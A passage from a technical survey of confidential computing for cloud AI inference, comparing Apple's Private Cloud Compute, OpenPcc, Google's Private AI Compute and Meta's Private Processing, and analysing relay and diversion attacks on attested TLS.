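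Apple therefore includes the firmware, the host and guest operating systems, and the application in the trusted computing base rather than relying on the barrier alone, and applies its rules on transparency and privileged access to all of them. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for this purpose, which outsiders can inspect. To attempt a side-channel attack, an insider would first have to get unapproved software onto a host that attests to what it runs.

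Because Apple includes the host in the trusted computing base, it has to check far more code than the builder of an SGX enclave. This seems to contradict the usual advice to keep that base small. But excluding the host would not make it harmless if side channels exist, and the hardware barrier remains in place if the host's software has a flaw.

Confidential computing also doesn't hide who sent a request or stop a provider from routing one person's requests to a particular machine. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, made a similar argument at a conference in June 2026. He ranked cloud AI services on four levels. Services at level 0 rely on policy. Level 1 requires an auditable, measured environment, level 2 adds transparency, anonymous authentication and non-targetability,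 and level 3 adds defences against side channels and supply-chain tampering. The scale is Apple's own and its upper levels closely follow PCC's features, so it works better as a checklist than as a neutral ranking.

#### A ledger of machines and two roots of trust

An attacker could buy a genuine server, extract its attestation key with a physical attack such as TEE.fail, and pass the machine off as part of PCC, because a manufacturer's certificate does not show whose building a chip is in. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, which makes it possible to reject unlisted machines. Apple has not explained in detail who consults the ledger and when. The ledger would also not reveal tampering that happened after Apple had listed a machine.

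For components that could leak user data if an attacker took them over, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. Stealing one company's signing key, or forcing that company to cooperate, is therefore not enough to fake an attestation. The second root is particularly important for Titan because Google both makes the chip and operates the servers. If Titan were the only root, Google would be attesting to its own servers, as Apple does with its own.

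The arrangement weakens *OpenPcc*'s objection because Apple no longer makes all the hardware that attests to the service. The objection still partly holds, since Apple approves all the software and keeps the ledger. Two roots of trust also help less against someone inside the building, who may be able to reach both chips in the same server.

#### Keys, parser and inference in separate compartments

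Apple divides the software on Google's servers so that a flaw in one part does not expose everything. A separate process reads each request inside its own namespace, which limits what the process can see of the rest of the system. If an attacker sends a malformed request that exploits a bug in the code that reads it, the attacker gains control of a process that handles only that request.

If the attacker gets further, into the inference software, the danger is greater because many users share it. Restarting a large model for every request would take too long, so Apple replaces the inference processes after a short time. This limits how long an intruder can stay and how much leftover data can build up. Apple has not said how long each process runs before it is replaced.

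An attacker who copied the inference software's memory would still not have the attested keys, which the server uses to prove its identity to users' devices, and so could not set up a fake server elsewhere. Apple keeps these keys in a separate confidential VM that receives no outside input. On Apple's own servers, the Secure Enclave holds them instead.

#### Which protections are active

In June 2026 Apple wrote that the service would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. The early service therefore lacked some of them, and Apple did not say which. Apple also promised to publish all the binaries, give researchers access to live nodes in a special research mode, and update the Security Guide later in the year. In July InfoQ still described the service as a preview and the Guide's update as still to come.

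Apple has since revised the Guide, but apparently not in the way it promised. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a larger revision on 7 July and a minor one on 14 August. After the July revision, the Guide's list of topics included AI agents, the decoding of images and video, and private retrieval of data from outside servers, but the ConductAtlas record has no chapter named for Google Cloud. ConductAtlas tracks only a short page, so it could have missed material Apple added to individual chapters. Apple's June announcement is still its latest known statement on the full set of protections, and anyone assessing the Google Cloud version should ask for evidence that those protections are active.

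## OpenPcc and the joint attestation of CPU and GPU

Apple approves all the software in its service, whether it runs on Apple's machines or Google's. A smaller company that wants to offer confidential inference has to use off-the-shelf hardware, usually an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, and each manufacturer vouches only for its own product. OpenPcc, an open-source prototype from June 2026, combines the evidence from an Intel TDX confidential VM and an NVIDIA H100 into one token, which the user's program checks before it sends a prompt.

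### Two valid reports, two different machines

Intel's signed report, called a quote, identifies the software in a confidential VM. NVIDIA's report, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes it, shows that a genuine Hopper GPU is running in confidential mode and includes the verifier's nonce. Neither report identifies the device at the other end of the bus.

Suppose a dishonest provider owns two servers. Server A runs a confidential VM attached to a GPU with confidential mode switched off. Server B contains an H100 in confidential mode that does no work for the user. The provider submits the CPU quote from A with the GPU report from B. Both signatures are valid, but the prompts go to the GPU in A, where the host can read them. A shared nonce proves that both reports are recent but does not prevent this attack, because the provider can pass the same nonce to both servers.

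*PRA-TLS* (2026) handles a related problem for two programs that should be on the same machine by having both derive a key that only that machine can produce. An Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU have no such shared secret when they leave the factory, so they have to create one when they first connect, in the SPDM handshake between the driver and the GPU.

### How OpenPcc starts a session

1. When the inference node starts, a program in its confidential VM generates a key pair. The private key stays in the VM until the node shuts down.

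2. The user's program asks a gateway for proof of the node's state. If the gateway has no valid token in its cache, it forwards the request to a node.

3. The node collects the quote and the GPU report and sends both to Intel Trust Authority, the verifier that Cohere also uses. The quote has a free field, which holds a hash of the verifier's nonce and the node's public key.

4. Intel's service checks both pieces of evidence and returns one signed token that covers them. The gateway passes the token and the public key to the user's program.

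5. The user's program checks the token's signature, the claims in it, and the hash of the public key. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

6. The program and the node agree on a session key. If the program has the private key a and the node has b, their public keys are aG and bG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Each side multiplies the other's public key by its own private key, and both get abG. They derive a 256-bit AES key from this shared secret.

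7. The program encrypts the prompt with AES-GCM. The gateway reads only the address of the node and forwards the rest. The node decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer with the same key.

The gateway receives aG and bG but cannot compute abG from them, so it never has access to plaintext and does not need a TEE. If it substitutes its own public key, the hash no longer matches. The hash protects users only if it is in the quote before the Intel chip signs the quote. *OpenPcc* is inconsistent about this, because the VM fills the field in one passage, while Intel's service adds the hash to the token in another.

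The signature check may have a weakness. The program downloads Intel's public keys from a web address in the token. It must first confirm that the address belongs to Intel; otherwise, an attacker could sign a false token and point the program to their own keys. The published description doesn't include this step.

The claims check covers the token's expiry time, the GPU's model, its secure boot and debug settings, and whether its firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values. On the CPU side, the VM must not be in debug mode, but the client accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate", meaning that the machine lacks current fixes. This is risky given the published attacks on TDX.

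### What ties the two reports together

The CPU's evidence includes the public key, but the GPU's report does not refer to it. The connection between the two devices is the software in the confidential VM, which is supposed to request a report from the GPU it will use.

If that software follows the protocol, the connection is strong, because the keys from the SPDM handshake protect the prompts on their way to the GPU. A host could forward the handshake to an H100 in another server, but then only that H100 could decrypt the prompts. The prompts would still reach a confidential GPU, though perhaps one in a less secure building.

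The user therefore has to know exactly what software the VM runs. OpenPcc's published list of checks includes only one CPU measurement, MRTD, which here identifies the virtual firmware. The operating system's kernel and the inference program load later, and TDX records them in other registers. A provider could keep the approved firmware, start a modified kernel and submit the GPU report from server B. The modified software could also copy the prompts.

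OpenPcc's security analysis assumes that the client compares measurements of the firmware, the kernel and the application. This comparison would be sufficient if outsiders had also reviewed the software, but the implementation as described does less than the analysis assumes. The prototype also starts from an ordinary Debian image, so users have no reproducible measurement to compare against.

Other designs depend on the CPU in a similar way. *C8s* (2026), an architecture for confidential Kubernetes clusters, puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report for each node and treats the CPU as the trust anchor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested a system in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has passed, which ties the attestation to the channel that carries the data. Trusted I/O would go further by moving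 the GPU's authentication into a trusted component outside the guest system.

All of these checks happen before or at the start of a session. *WarpGuard* (2026) instead monitors execution and ties each program that the GPU runs to the place in the CPU's code that launched it. This can detect an attacker who takes over correctly measured software after the checks. *WarpGuard* reports moderate overhead, but it is intended for embedded devices, so its overhead in a large model server is unknown.

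OpenPcc's token combines one CPU quote with one GPU report. The largest models must be split across several GPUs, and OpenPcc does not yet specify how a token should describe such a model.

### What each stage costs

OpenPcc's developers tested it on one server with an Intel Xeon processor and an 80-gigabyte H100. The node, the gateway and the user's program ran in three virtual machines on that server, so the results don't include internet delay. The node served Llama-3 8B with vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program.

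| Stage | Time | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and verifying the CPU and GPU evidence | 2,032 ms, or 3,305 ms from a cold start | For each new token |
| The client's three checks | 1.53 ms | When a client receives a token |
| Computing the shared secret | 0.378 ms | When a client derives a session key |
| AES-GCM encryption of 1 to 64 kilobytes | 0.001 to 0.011 ms | For each message |

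Attestation takes far longer than everything else, so the gateway caches each token and serves it to many users. If N requests share a token, the developers calculate the average attestation cost per request as

2,032 ms / N + 1.53 ms.

This averages about 22 ms per request over 100 requests and 3.6 ms over 1,000. At the measured speed of 88 tokens per second, with 128-token answers, a single stream completes about 206 requests in five minutes, so the average is about 11.4 ms. The wait is uneven, because whoever arrives after a token has expired waits the full two seconds. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes an earlier prototype with an AMD processor and an H100 that attests at the start of every chat, which takes two to six seconds.

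To test the whole system, the developers compared OpenPcc with the same gateway and model server running without TDX or confidential mode. They varied the prompt from 32 to 1,024 tokens and the batch, the number of prompts processed together, up to 64. Across 16 combinations, the median increase in the time to the first token was 6.73 per cent, and the largest was 28.9 per cent, for a single 32-token prompt. After the first token, generation was typically 3.78 per cent slower.

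*OpenPcc* attributes the 28.9 per cent mainly to the attestation call on the first request. That seems unlikely, because each result is the median of 50 requests after ten warm-up requests, and one slow call barely affects a median. Fixed overhead on every request, such as encrypted transfers to the GPU, is a better explanation. The developers say they separate OpenPcc's overhead from that of the TEE hardware, but they did not test the hardware protections without OpenPcc, so the 6.73 per cent is the overhead of both together.

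### Cached tokens and freshness

Intel's tokens expire after five minutes, and neither the gateway nor the client uses one after that. If NVIDIA revoked the GPU's certificate just after Intel's check, users would not find out until the token expired. The user's clock also has to be correct, because the nonce in the token comes from Intel's service, not from the user's program.

Five minutes is short compared with the age of the measurements, which date from the VM's start. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. A design that releases keys to weights can run a fresh check each time because it needs only one per launch. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that every launch gets a single-use challenge under the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard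 from the company OPAQUE. A chat service has more reason to cache because thousands of users each want assurance.

The lifetime of the node's key is a bigger problem than the lifetime of the token. A node that runs for 30 days may present 8,640 tokens, all for the same public key. An attacker who steals the private key on the last day can decrypt every request he has recorded since the node started, because each request includes the client's public key in plaintext. Shortening the token's life does not help, but the node could generate a new key pair for each token and erase the old one once the last session using it ended. Generating a key pair takes very little time compared with a two-second attestation.

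### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on sensitive data from users' phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the design. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it for Google over 100 person-days, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results.

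As with Apple's service, a request first passes through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. It then reaches a front-end server in an AMD SEV-SNP confidential VM. Another server chooses where the model will run, and a third filters the answer for violations of Google's policies and for copyrighted text. Each server handles plaintext inside its own TEE and encrypts it again for the next.

Google runs the model on its own accelerators, in what it calls a "hardened TPU platform" with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Administrators cannot open a shell on it. Google's TPUs had no confidential mode until the 8tx, so the original platform probably relies more on Google's control of its software and buildings.

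The user's phone encrypts its data for a public key built into its software and does not verify the hardware's signature itself. Google's Keystore holds the private key and uses it for the front end only if the front end has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the front end's attestation. In RFC 9334's terms, Google operates the attester and is both the verifier and the relying party, and the phone trusts the outcome.

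Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could have Borg Prime approve a server that copies prompts. They consider this unavoidable because Google builds the hardware that processes the data. That reasoning applies to the TPU but not to the check on the front end, because a phone could verify AMD's signature directly, as OpenPcc's client verifies Intel's. A false approval from Borg Prime would then not be enough to make the phone trust the server.

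The review produced 11 findings, three of medium risk and none higher. It did not cover the AMD-based platform. At the time, Google published only hashes of its server programs, and outside auditors needed access to its internal systems to check what was running. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google published an updated brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and a new audit. Phones will be able to check the software before they send data. That would remove the main weakness in the original design, provided outsiders can also inspect the programs behind the hashes.

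### Seven properties and their grades

OpenPcc draws seven properties from six earlier designs and grades each design on them. These are its grades for the three industrial designs and for itself.

| Property | Google | Anthropic | Apple | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext exists only inside the inference node | Met | Partly | Met | Met |
| No user data survives the request | Met | Partly | Met | Met |
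| Anyone can rebuild the software and its measurement | Not met | Not met | Partly | Met |
| Requests cannot be linked to a user | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| The user can check the node before sending a prompt | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| The operator does not control the root of trust | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| The service runs on hardware anyone can buy | Partly | Partly | Not met | Met |

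OpenPcc's perfect score applies to the intended design, not the prototype. In a section on future work, the developers concede that the prototype has no relay, which exposes users' network addresses to the gateway, and no reproducible image or transparency log. The prototype therefore fails on two properties, and it only partly meets the attestation requirement because of the gap in the CPU measurements.

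Google's grade for the root of trust contradicts the text of *OpenPcc*, which criticises both Google and Apple for operating the service and the hardware root of trust. The text is right, because Google's brief names its own Titan chip as the root and internal values as the reference, although AMD supplies the front end's TEE. The grade for attestation is also too generous for the 2025 version, since the phone relied on Google's verifier. The grade for plaintext is too generous because several servers besides the inference node decrypt each request. Google deserves at most "partly" for hardware; its launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, presents the service as "one integrated Google tech stack".

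The table marks attestation as "not met" for Anthropic's planned system, but the text lists the system among three designs that provide attestation. They disagree because Anthropic's own key server does the checking, not the user. The developers define attestation by what the user can check, so the table is closer to their definition. The table's full mark for the root of trust is harder to defend, because Anthropic also signs the code.

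Apple's grades apply only to servers with Apple's chips. In Google's data centres, Apple uses other manufacturers' hardware and, for sensitive components, two independent roots of trust, so its two lowest grades should rise to "partly" for those servers. Apple gets its "partly" for reproducible builds because it publishes its binaries, although outsiders cannot rebuild them.

### The KV cache

A model's working data can reveal a prompt even after the server has deleted the text. As the model reads, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in every layer, and stores them so that it doesn't have to repeat the work for each new word. In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers and eight sets of 128 keys and values per layer, this KV cache takes up

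2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token,

or about 134 megabytes for a 1,024-token prompt. *OpenPcc* cites work by Luo and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, both from 2025, as showing that an attacker who obtains these numbers can reconstruct the prompt.

The cache is normally in the GPU's memory. OpenPcc's security analysis assumes that the H100 encrypts this memory, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and Gu and colleagues both report that it does not. The cache's secrecy therefore depends on the GPU's firewall and on deleting the cache promptly. OpenPcc's design erases the cache before the answer leaves the node. According to its security analysis, however, the next request overwrites GPU memory. Overwriting is less safe than explicit erasure, because old data could remain until another request used the same space. The developers did not measure the overhead of explicit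 erasure.

Deletion also rules out a common way to start answers sooner. When two prompts begin with the same text, programs such as vLLM can reuse the cached states for that part. If customers share a cache, one of them can work out another's prompt by sending guesses and timing the replies. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, and the attacker can then extend the guess a little at a time. A TEE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is an ordinary customer who needs no access to the host. The server has to keep a separate cache for each user or not reuse cached states at all. If it keeps nothing, it has to process the whole conversation again at each turn of a chat.

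Operators increasingly want to keep these caches longer. TechRadar's *'The GPU never reads the same text twice'* (2026) lists several products that save them to disk, including NVIDIA's Dynamo. One, Corbenic's Galahad, encrypts the saved data and identifies each entry by the exact text, the model and the customer, which should keep one customer from matching another's entries. In a confidential service, the encryption key would have to stay inside the TEE, since the disk belongs to the host. The host could keep copies of the encrypted files, so reliable deletion would require destroying the key.

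Google's Private AI Compute has until now erased everything at the end of a task, but Google plans to let it keep users' context. Help Net Security reports that the system will store this context in an encrypted database for each user, with the keys only on that user's devices, and that a TEE will decrypt it temporarily when the model needs it. A stolen database would be useless without the keys, but an attacker who compromised the TEE during a session could obtain far more than a single prompt.

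Crashes can also leak data. Google disabled memory dumps for the programs that handle prompts, and Anderson and colleagues watched Google crash three of these programs, none of which produced a dump. Developers could still read the programs' error output. Google says it automatically removes user data from that output, but the reviewers could not verify this.

### Sizes and timing of encrypted traffic

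AES-GCM does not hide the length of a message, because the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext plus a fixed-size tag. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's service added no padding, so anyone watching the network could infer the lengths of requests and answers. They consider this leak generally harmless on its own, but it can help an observer confirm a guess about the content.

Streaming reveals more if the server sends each token in a separate encrypted message, because an observer then learns the length of each token and the pauses between them. At OpenPcc's speed of 88 tokens per second, a message would leave about every 11 milliseconds. OpenPcc excludes side channels from its threat model and describes no padding. A server could pad every message to the same size and send tokens in groups at regular intervals. At that speed, groups of 16 would delay a token by up to 0.18 seconds,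 which most readers would hardly notice. An observer could still learn the total length of the answer unless the server padded that too.

Timing can also undo the anonymity that a relay provides. A phone that uses Google's service first proves to one server that it is genuine, then sends its anonymous request to another server shortly afterwards. If only one person is using the service then, Google can match the two events. Someone who regularly uploads large documents, or always sends two requests together, is also easier to recognise. Anderson and colleagues rate the risk as medium and the attack as difficult, but warn that a lone insider could attempt it with little chance of detection. Google replied that its many simultaneous users add enough noise to make matching hard. That noise protects people less at quiet times, and an unusual request stands out at any time. A phone could separate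 the two events by hours if it obtained its tokens well in advance, as Macs do for Apple's service.

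## Meta's Private Processing and the relay attack on attested TLS

A user of OpenPcc could receive genuine reports from two different machines and think they came from the same one. Similarly, an attestation report may not be tied to the network connection that delivers it. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden argued that several products have this weakness, including Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's AI features.

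WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers normally cannot read them. But a language model needs the plaintext to summarise messages, and Meta runs the model on its own servers. Private Processing puts the model in TEEs to prevent Meta's staff and other systems from reading the messages.

### From the phone to the model

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how a phone reaches the model.

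1. The phone obtains anonymous credentials, which prove that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without naming the user.

2. It downloads the public keys for Oblivious HTTP from another company's servers.

3. It connects to Meta's gateway through a third-party relay, as Apple's devices do.

4. It opens an encrypted session with the TEE using RA-TLS, a protocol that combines TLS with remote attestation. The phone checks the TEE's measurements against a ledger that a third party keeps.

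5. It sends the messages over this session. The TEE holds them only in volatile memory and deletes them after processing, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Meta uses Fastly to run the relay and Cloudflare to keep the log. The log covers signed images of the TEE software and hashes of the prompts that Meta gives the model. Logging the prompts is sensible because a new instruction can change what the model does with a message even if the software stays the same. However, a hash shows only that Meta changed a prompt, not what the prompt contains.

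The model runs in AMD SEV-SNP confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, Meta acknowledges in its white paper that GPU memory is unencrypted and NVLink traffic is in plaintext, the two gaps that Gu and colleagues reported on Hopper GPUs. Meta relies on the chip's packaging and on the GPU's ability to lock its memory during a reset, and it is evaluating NVLink encryption for newer hardware. Meta has since used the system for private conversations with its assistant, and *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* reports the same two gaps in that deployment.

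### Two audits

Meta hired two security firms to examine the system. NCC Group began in late January 2025 and spent 115 person-days on it, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. The NCC Group (2025) report covers the relay, the attested connection, the transparency log, the configuration of the VMs and GPUs, the choice of models and what the servers record. Heise online counts 21 findings in the report. CyberInsider describes the verdict as favourable on privacy, but with warnings about critical dependencies and remaining points of attack.

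Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a twelve-week review: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Two of the medium-severity issues involve key rotation. If Meta gave one user a unique key, the key would identify that user's requests despite the relay.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains the more serious findings. The confidential VM loaded some configuration after the measurement was taken, so a host could change how the software behaved without changing the measurement. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the guest system, so a malicious hypervisor could falsify them to gain access to memory. The check on AMD's security patches relied on the version the firmware reported about itself, although AMD's certificate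 contains a more trustworthy one. Finally, the evidence included no nonce from the phone, so an attacker who stole a session key could have kept using it with old evidence.

An attacker could exploit each of these flaws without breaking AMD's memory encryption, because the phone relied on something that the attestation did not cover or did not prove. Trail of Bits advises developers to measure all critical data, distrust anything unmeasured, and test how the system reacts when a component misbehaves.

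Trail of Bits says that Meta patched the flaws before launch. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta "addressed" all 28 issues, though addressing the twelve informational ones may not have involved changing the code.

Even with a nonce, the machine that produced the evidence may not be the one at the other end of the connection. Sardar (2026) notes that this problem remained after the Trail of Bits audit.

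### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

In ordinary TLS, the client and server first agree on a shared secret. The server then sends a certificate and signs the exchange with the matching private key. A certificate authority vouches that this key belongs to a domain such as example.com, so the client knows whose server it has reached but not what software runs there.

Attested TLS lets a client verify what software a server runs, but some versions drop ordinary TLS's check of whose server it is. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) points out that in Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft, the server sends attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate and signs with a temporary key.

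Suppose a phone user wants to send messages to a genuine server, and an attacker on the network controls a compromised machine. In a relay attack, the phone receives evidence from the genuine server, but its encrypted connection ends at the compromised machine. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) defines a diversion attack as one in which the attacker uses the attestation key of a real chip, located anywhere in the world, to sign false evidence for the compromised machine. Attackers can extract such keys, as the section on TEE.fail explains. In both attacks, the phone's checks succeed and the attacker reads the messages.

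| Statement | Has the phone verified it? | True in a relay? | True in a diversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key certified by the chip's manufacturer signed the evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The evidence is recent | Yes, if it includes the phone's nonce | Yes | Yes |
| Only an intact chip can use that key | No, assumed | Yes | No |
| The connection ends at the machine that produced the evidence | No, assumed | No | Yes |
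| The connection ends at the intended provider's server | No, unless a separate certificate proves it | No | No |

Relay and diversion attacks need different remedies. Tying the evidence more tightly to the connection can stop a relay but not a diversion, in which the evidence and the connection already belong together. News coverage has often failed to distinguish the two. For example, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) introduces the flaw as a diversion attack and then reports tests that concerned relays.

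### The formal model

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied protocols that send the evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which client and server agree on keys. They modelled TLS 1.3 in ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol description for ways an attacker could violate a stated property. ProVerif assumes the cryptography is sound, so the attacks it finds come from the protocol's design.

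The property they tested relates a piece of evidence, *ev*, to a secret key. If the client accepts *ev* on a connection with key *k*, and a server issued *ev* on a connection with key *k′*, the two keys must be the same:

Client(*ev*, *k*) and Server(*ev*, *k′*) ⟹ *k* = *k′*

In a relay they differ, because the client shares its key with the compromised machine and not with the server that issued the evidence.

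A TLS handshake produces several secrets in turn, so the researchers tested the property at three levels. Level 1 concerns the shared secret from the Diffie–Hellman exchange, the method OpenPcc also uses. Level 2 concerns the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake, which depends on that secret and on each side's first message. Level 3 concerns the key that encrypts the client's actual data, which depends on the whole exchange up to the server's last handshake message. A protocol that satisfies level 3 also satisfies the lower two. Only level 3 protects a prompt, because the client encrypts its prompt with the level 3 key.

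The model assumes that an attacker may obtain the temporary private key the server uses to sign the handshake. This is a strong assumption, since the key should never leave the TEE. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list ways an attacker could obtain it: a bug in the server's code, poor random numbers when the confidential VM creates the key, or an operator who supplies the key from outside. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which sometimes returned insufficiently random values while reporting success. They acknowledge that this flaw does not show that any particular attested TLS product is compromised.

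The model also leaves out diversion attacks, which the team had analysed earlier, and covers only connections in which the server proves its identity and the client does not. It therefore addresses only whether the evidence and the connection belong together.

### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

Designers can tie evidence to a connection through the free field that OpenPcc fills with a hash of a nonce and the node's public key. The researchers tested seven options for the data in this field, along with their own proposal. Three of the seven include an early exporter, a value that both sides can calculate from the client's first handshake message.

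Besides Private Processing, the products involved are Contrast, Edgeless Systems' tool for running containers in confidential VMs, and Cocos AI, a platform that lets several parties compute jointly on their data. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, also had a proof of concept.

| Data in the evidence | Highest level reached | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | None | Private Processing, in the researchers' lists of July and August 2026 |
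| A separate nonce for attestation | None | No product listed |
| Early exporter | 1 | No product listed |
| The server's public key | None | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | 1 | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and public key | None | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, the Consortium's proof of concept and Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | 1 | An IETF draft that its authors later withdrew |
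| The researchers' own proposal | 2 | No product listed |

Nonces fail because they are not secret. A genuine server will answer a nonce no matter who forwards it, so the answer does not show who is at the other end. A public key gives protection only while the matching private key stays inside the TEE. Sardar and colleagues therefore argue that the field has to depend on a secret unique to the connection. Their proposal does this but reaches only level 2, because the server sends its evidence before the handshake is complete. They conclude that level 3 may be impossible if evidence is sent only during the handshake.

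Some designs look equally bad in the table but are not equally easy to attack. In the August version of *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) listed Meta under the TLS nonce. If they described Meta's earlier version correctly, a relay did not require a stolen key. In September, Sardar and colleagues listed an "updated spec" from Meta that combines an attestation nonce with the server's public key. An attacker would now have to obtain the private key first, which is a substantial improvement even though both versions fail the formal test.

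### The CVE and the vendors' replies

This research led to a public vulnerability identifier, CVE-2026-33697. Its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel processors. SC Media connects the identifier with Private Processing and Contrast, but the entry mentions neither. Edgeless Systems published a separate advisory for Contrast on 29 July 2026, with a severity score of 7.4 out of 10.

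The CVE has a score of 7.5. Sardar and colleagues point out that this is higher than the scores of well-known attacks on TEE hardware and equal to that of Heartbleed, a TLS bug from 2014. The comparison with Heartbleed is misleading because anyone on the internet could exploit that bug, whereas OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) shows that the newer score assumes local access and a complex attack. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* adds that the attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel attack to get the temporary key. Sardar and colleagues stress that physical access is not always necessary, which is compatible with OffSeq's description.

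Their September draft lists 14 published vulnerability records for this kind of attestation, some with severity scores above 9. That total exaggerates how widespread the problem is, because three records describe the same flaw in Cocos AI and seven come from one company, Privasys. The highest-scoring record concerns Contrast's failure to detect some substituted software images, which is a different problem from tying evidence to a connection.

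The affected developers have mostly accepted the finding about relays. The researchers first told a vendor on 7 October 2025 and received an acknowledgement in December. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes the flaw from Cocos AI's side and discusses how to migrate from the old design. The Consortium archived its proof of concept in July 2026, and Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake in September. The researchers' timeline lists no advisory or acknowledgement from Meta, and in their September draft they maintain that Private Processing and Contrast remain vulnerable.

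For Private Processing, this conclusion rests on a model of the protocol. The researchers say that they took no real data from any system and have not published working attack code. They also do not report that anyone has read WhatsApp messages this way. But Meta runs the gateway and the network in front of the TEEs, so Meta or an intruder in its network would be well placed to attempt a relay. Private Processing should protect users from both, so its design should not rely on either of them choosing not to attack.

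### Attestation after the handshake

The researchers recommend that the client and server exchange evidence immediately after the TLS handshake, before the client sends anything secret. Both sides can then derive a value from the finished session and include it in the evidence. If the connection ends at a compromised machine, the genuine server has a different session with different keys, so the value in its evidence does not match the client's.

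Sardar and colleagues believe this method can reach level 3, but without a proof, this claim is weaker than their formal results against the other designs. The method also lets a client ask for new evidence during a long session, whereas evidence sent in the handshake describes the server only at the start.

The main drawback is another round trip before the first prompt. In a 2024 conference abstract, Sardar preferred attestation during the handshake because it avoided this delay and seemed to offer high security, but he has since changed his recommendation because of the formal analysis. For a chat service, the delay is likely to be short compared with the two seconds that OpenPcc needed to collect and verify its evidence.

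Other designs keep the ordinary certificate and add attestation beside it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which attests that the server's half of the current key exchange originated inside the protected VM. An outsider without the secret behind that half cannot calculate the shared secret. TLSLatch requires no changes to applications, TLS libraries or certificates, which could make it easier to adopt than a new version of TLS. Its evidence concerns the key exchange and not the final application key, so it would be worth testing in the same formal model.

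Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends "attest-then-provision", in which a TEE must pass attestation before it receives its service credentials. He argues that the flaw lies in one way of connecting attestation to the network and leaves the hardware root of trust intact. He is right about relay attacks, but he is an executive at Anjuna, which sells the alternative he recommends. His approach still depends on keeping the credentials secret. It is safest if the TEE generates its own private key and receives only a certificate for it, because a key supplied to the TEE has already existed outside it.

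### Whose server, and where?

To prevent diversion, the client needs to know which organisation operates a server as well as what software it runs. A conventional certificate can identify the organisation, so an attacker with a stolen attestation key would also need that organisation's private key or a false certificate.

The client can also require a particular machine. Apple's ledger of Google Cloud hardware makes this possible for one service. A verifier can compare the identifiers of AMD and Intel processors with such a list, but someone has to compile the list and keep it current. Participants in the IETF's discussions have asked how a client should obtain the legitimate identifiers, and attested TLS does not yet have a general method for this.

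A provider that extracts the key from one of its own listed servers would still pass. Phones that use Private Processing compare the software's measurements with Cloudflare's log, but that log records software images and prompts, not individual chips.

Location is harder to prove. A hospital that must keep its records in one country has to trust whoever links the machine's identifier to a building, usually the data centre's operator, and needs to find out if the machine moves. Sardar and colleagues quote Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as telling The Register that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements of digital sovereignty.

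### The SEAT working group

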